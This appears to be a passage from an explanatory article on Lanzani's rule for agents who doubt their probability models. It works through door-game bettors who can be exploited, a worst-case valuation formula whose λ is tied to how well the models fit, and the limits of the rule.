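The principal can exploit all three main bettors because each has posteriors that are not weighted averages of the correct ones. He can offer the second bettor a bet that loses 101 if the car is behind A, wins 199 if it is behind B and loses 401 if it is behind C. The bettor accepts it only after a opens, when he loses an average of 1. The principal profits because the bettor's odds of B against C, 66 to 32, are slightly too high. If they were exactly 2 to 1, the bettor would refuse. The probability he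 gives to A only makes the bet less attractive to him.

### A rule for agents who doubt their models

Lanzani proposes a way for an agent to limit the damage without knowing what is wrong with his model. The agent updates his probabilities for his models by Bayes' rule as usual, but becomes more cautious in his choices if none of them fits the data well. For each model q, he looks for the distribution p that would make his action turn out worst, with a penalty for moving away from q. He then averages over models, using his current probabilities. The value of an action is

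Σ (probability of q) × min over p of [average payoff under p + D(p, q)/λ]

The number λ measures his concern about error. When it is close to zero, even a small departure from q carries a heavy penalty, so he maximizes his expected payoff. He prepares for much worse cases when λ is large.

Lanzani's rule ties λ to the evidence. After t observations, the agent compares the highest probability that any of his models gives the data with the highest that any distribution in a much wider set gives it. λ is the logarithm of the ratio of the second to the first, divided by t and by a constant c. As t grows, λ shrinks to zero if one of his models is correct. Otherwise it approaches his best model's divergence from the true distribution, divided by c.

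In the coin example, λ settles at 0.081/c. The agent still thinks that heads has probability 0.4, but he values a bet on tails above zero only if λ is below 0.405. If c is less than 0.2, he eventually stops betting and so stops losing money. If his models included one in which heads has probability 0.6, his concern would fade and he would bet on heads, for an average gain of 0.2.

Lanzani proves that, with a suitable c, an agent who follows the rule earns nearly as much on average in the long run as he could have guaranteed himself and, if one of his models is nearly right, nearly as much as the best action would earn. The proof assumes that the same model fits best whatever the agent does, and that learning what one action leads to also reveals what the others lead to. The right c depends on the decision. In some problems, a rule that reacts much more weakly or strongly to poor fit lacks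 at least one of these properties.

The rule addresses one of the three errors, misweighting. Lanzani assumes that every model gives positive probability to everything that can happen and none to what cannot. In the door game, only the first bettor meets both conditions. If he learns after each round where the car was, his λ approaches 0.057/c. With c = 0.1, he eventually refuses the bet that wins 3 or loses 2. But he still gives B and C equal probability, and he would still accept the same bet at a quarter of the size, losing an average of 0.08 per round.

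If the second bettor used the formula anyway, he would behave as if his utility were bounded, because the worst-case calculation is equivalent to giving a gain of x a utility of −exp(−λx). With c = 0.1, no payout would persuade him to risk 1 on A, but the bookmaker could still take almost 0.1 from him for certain in each round.

The formula would help the third bettor even less. The divergence D(p, q) is infinite for any p that allows something q rules out. λ is finite until he sees his model fail, so when a is open he never considers that the car might be behind C, and he bets on B as recklessly as before.
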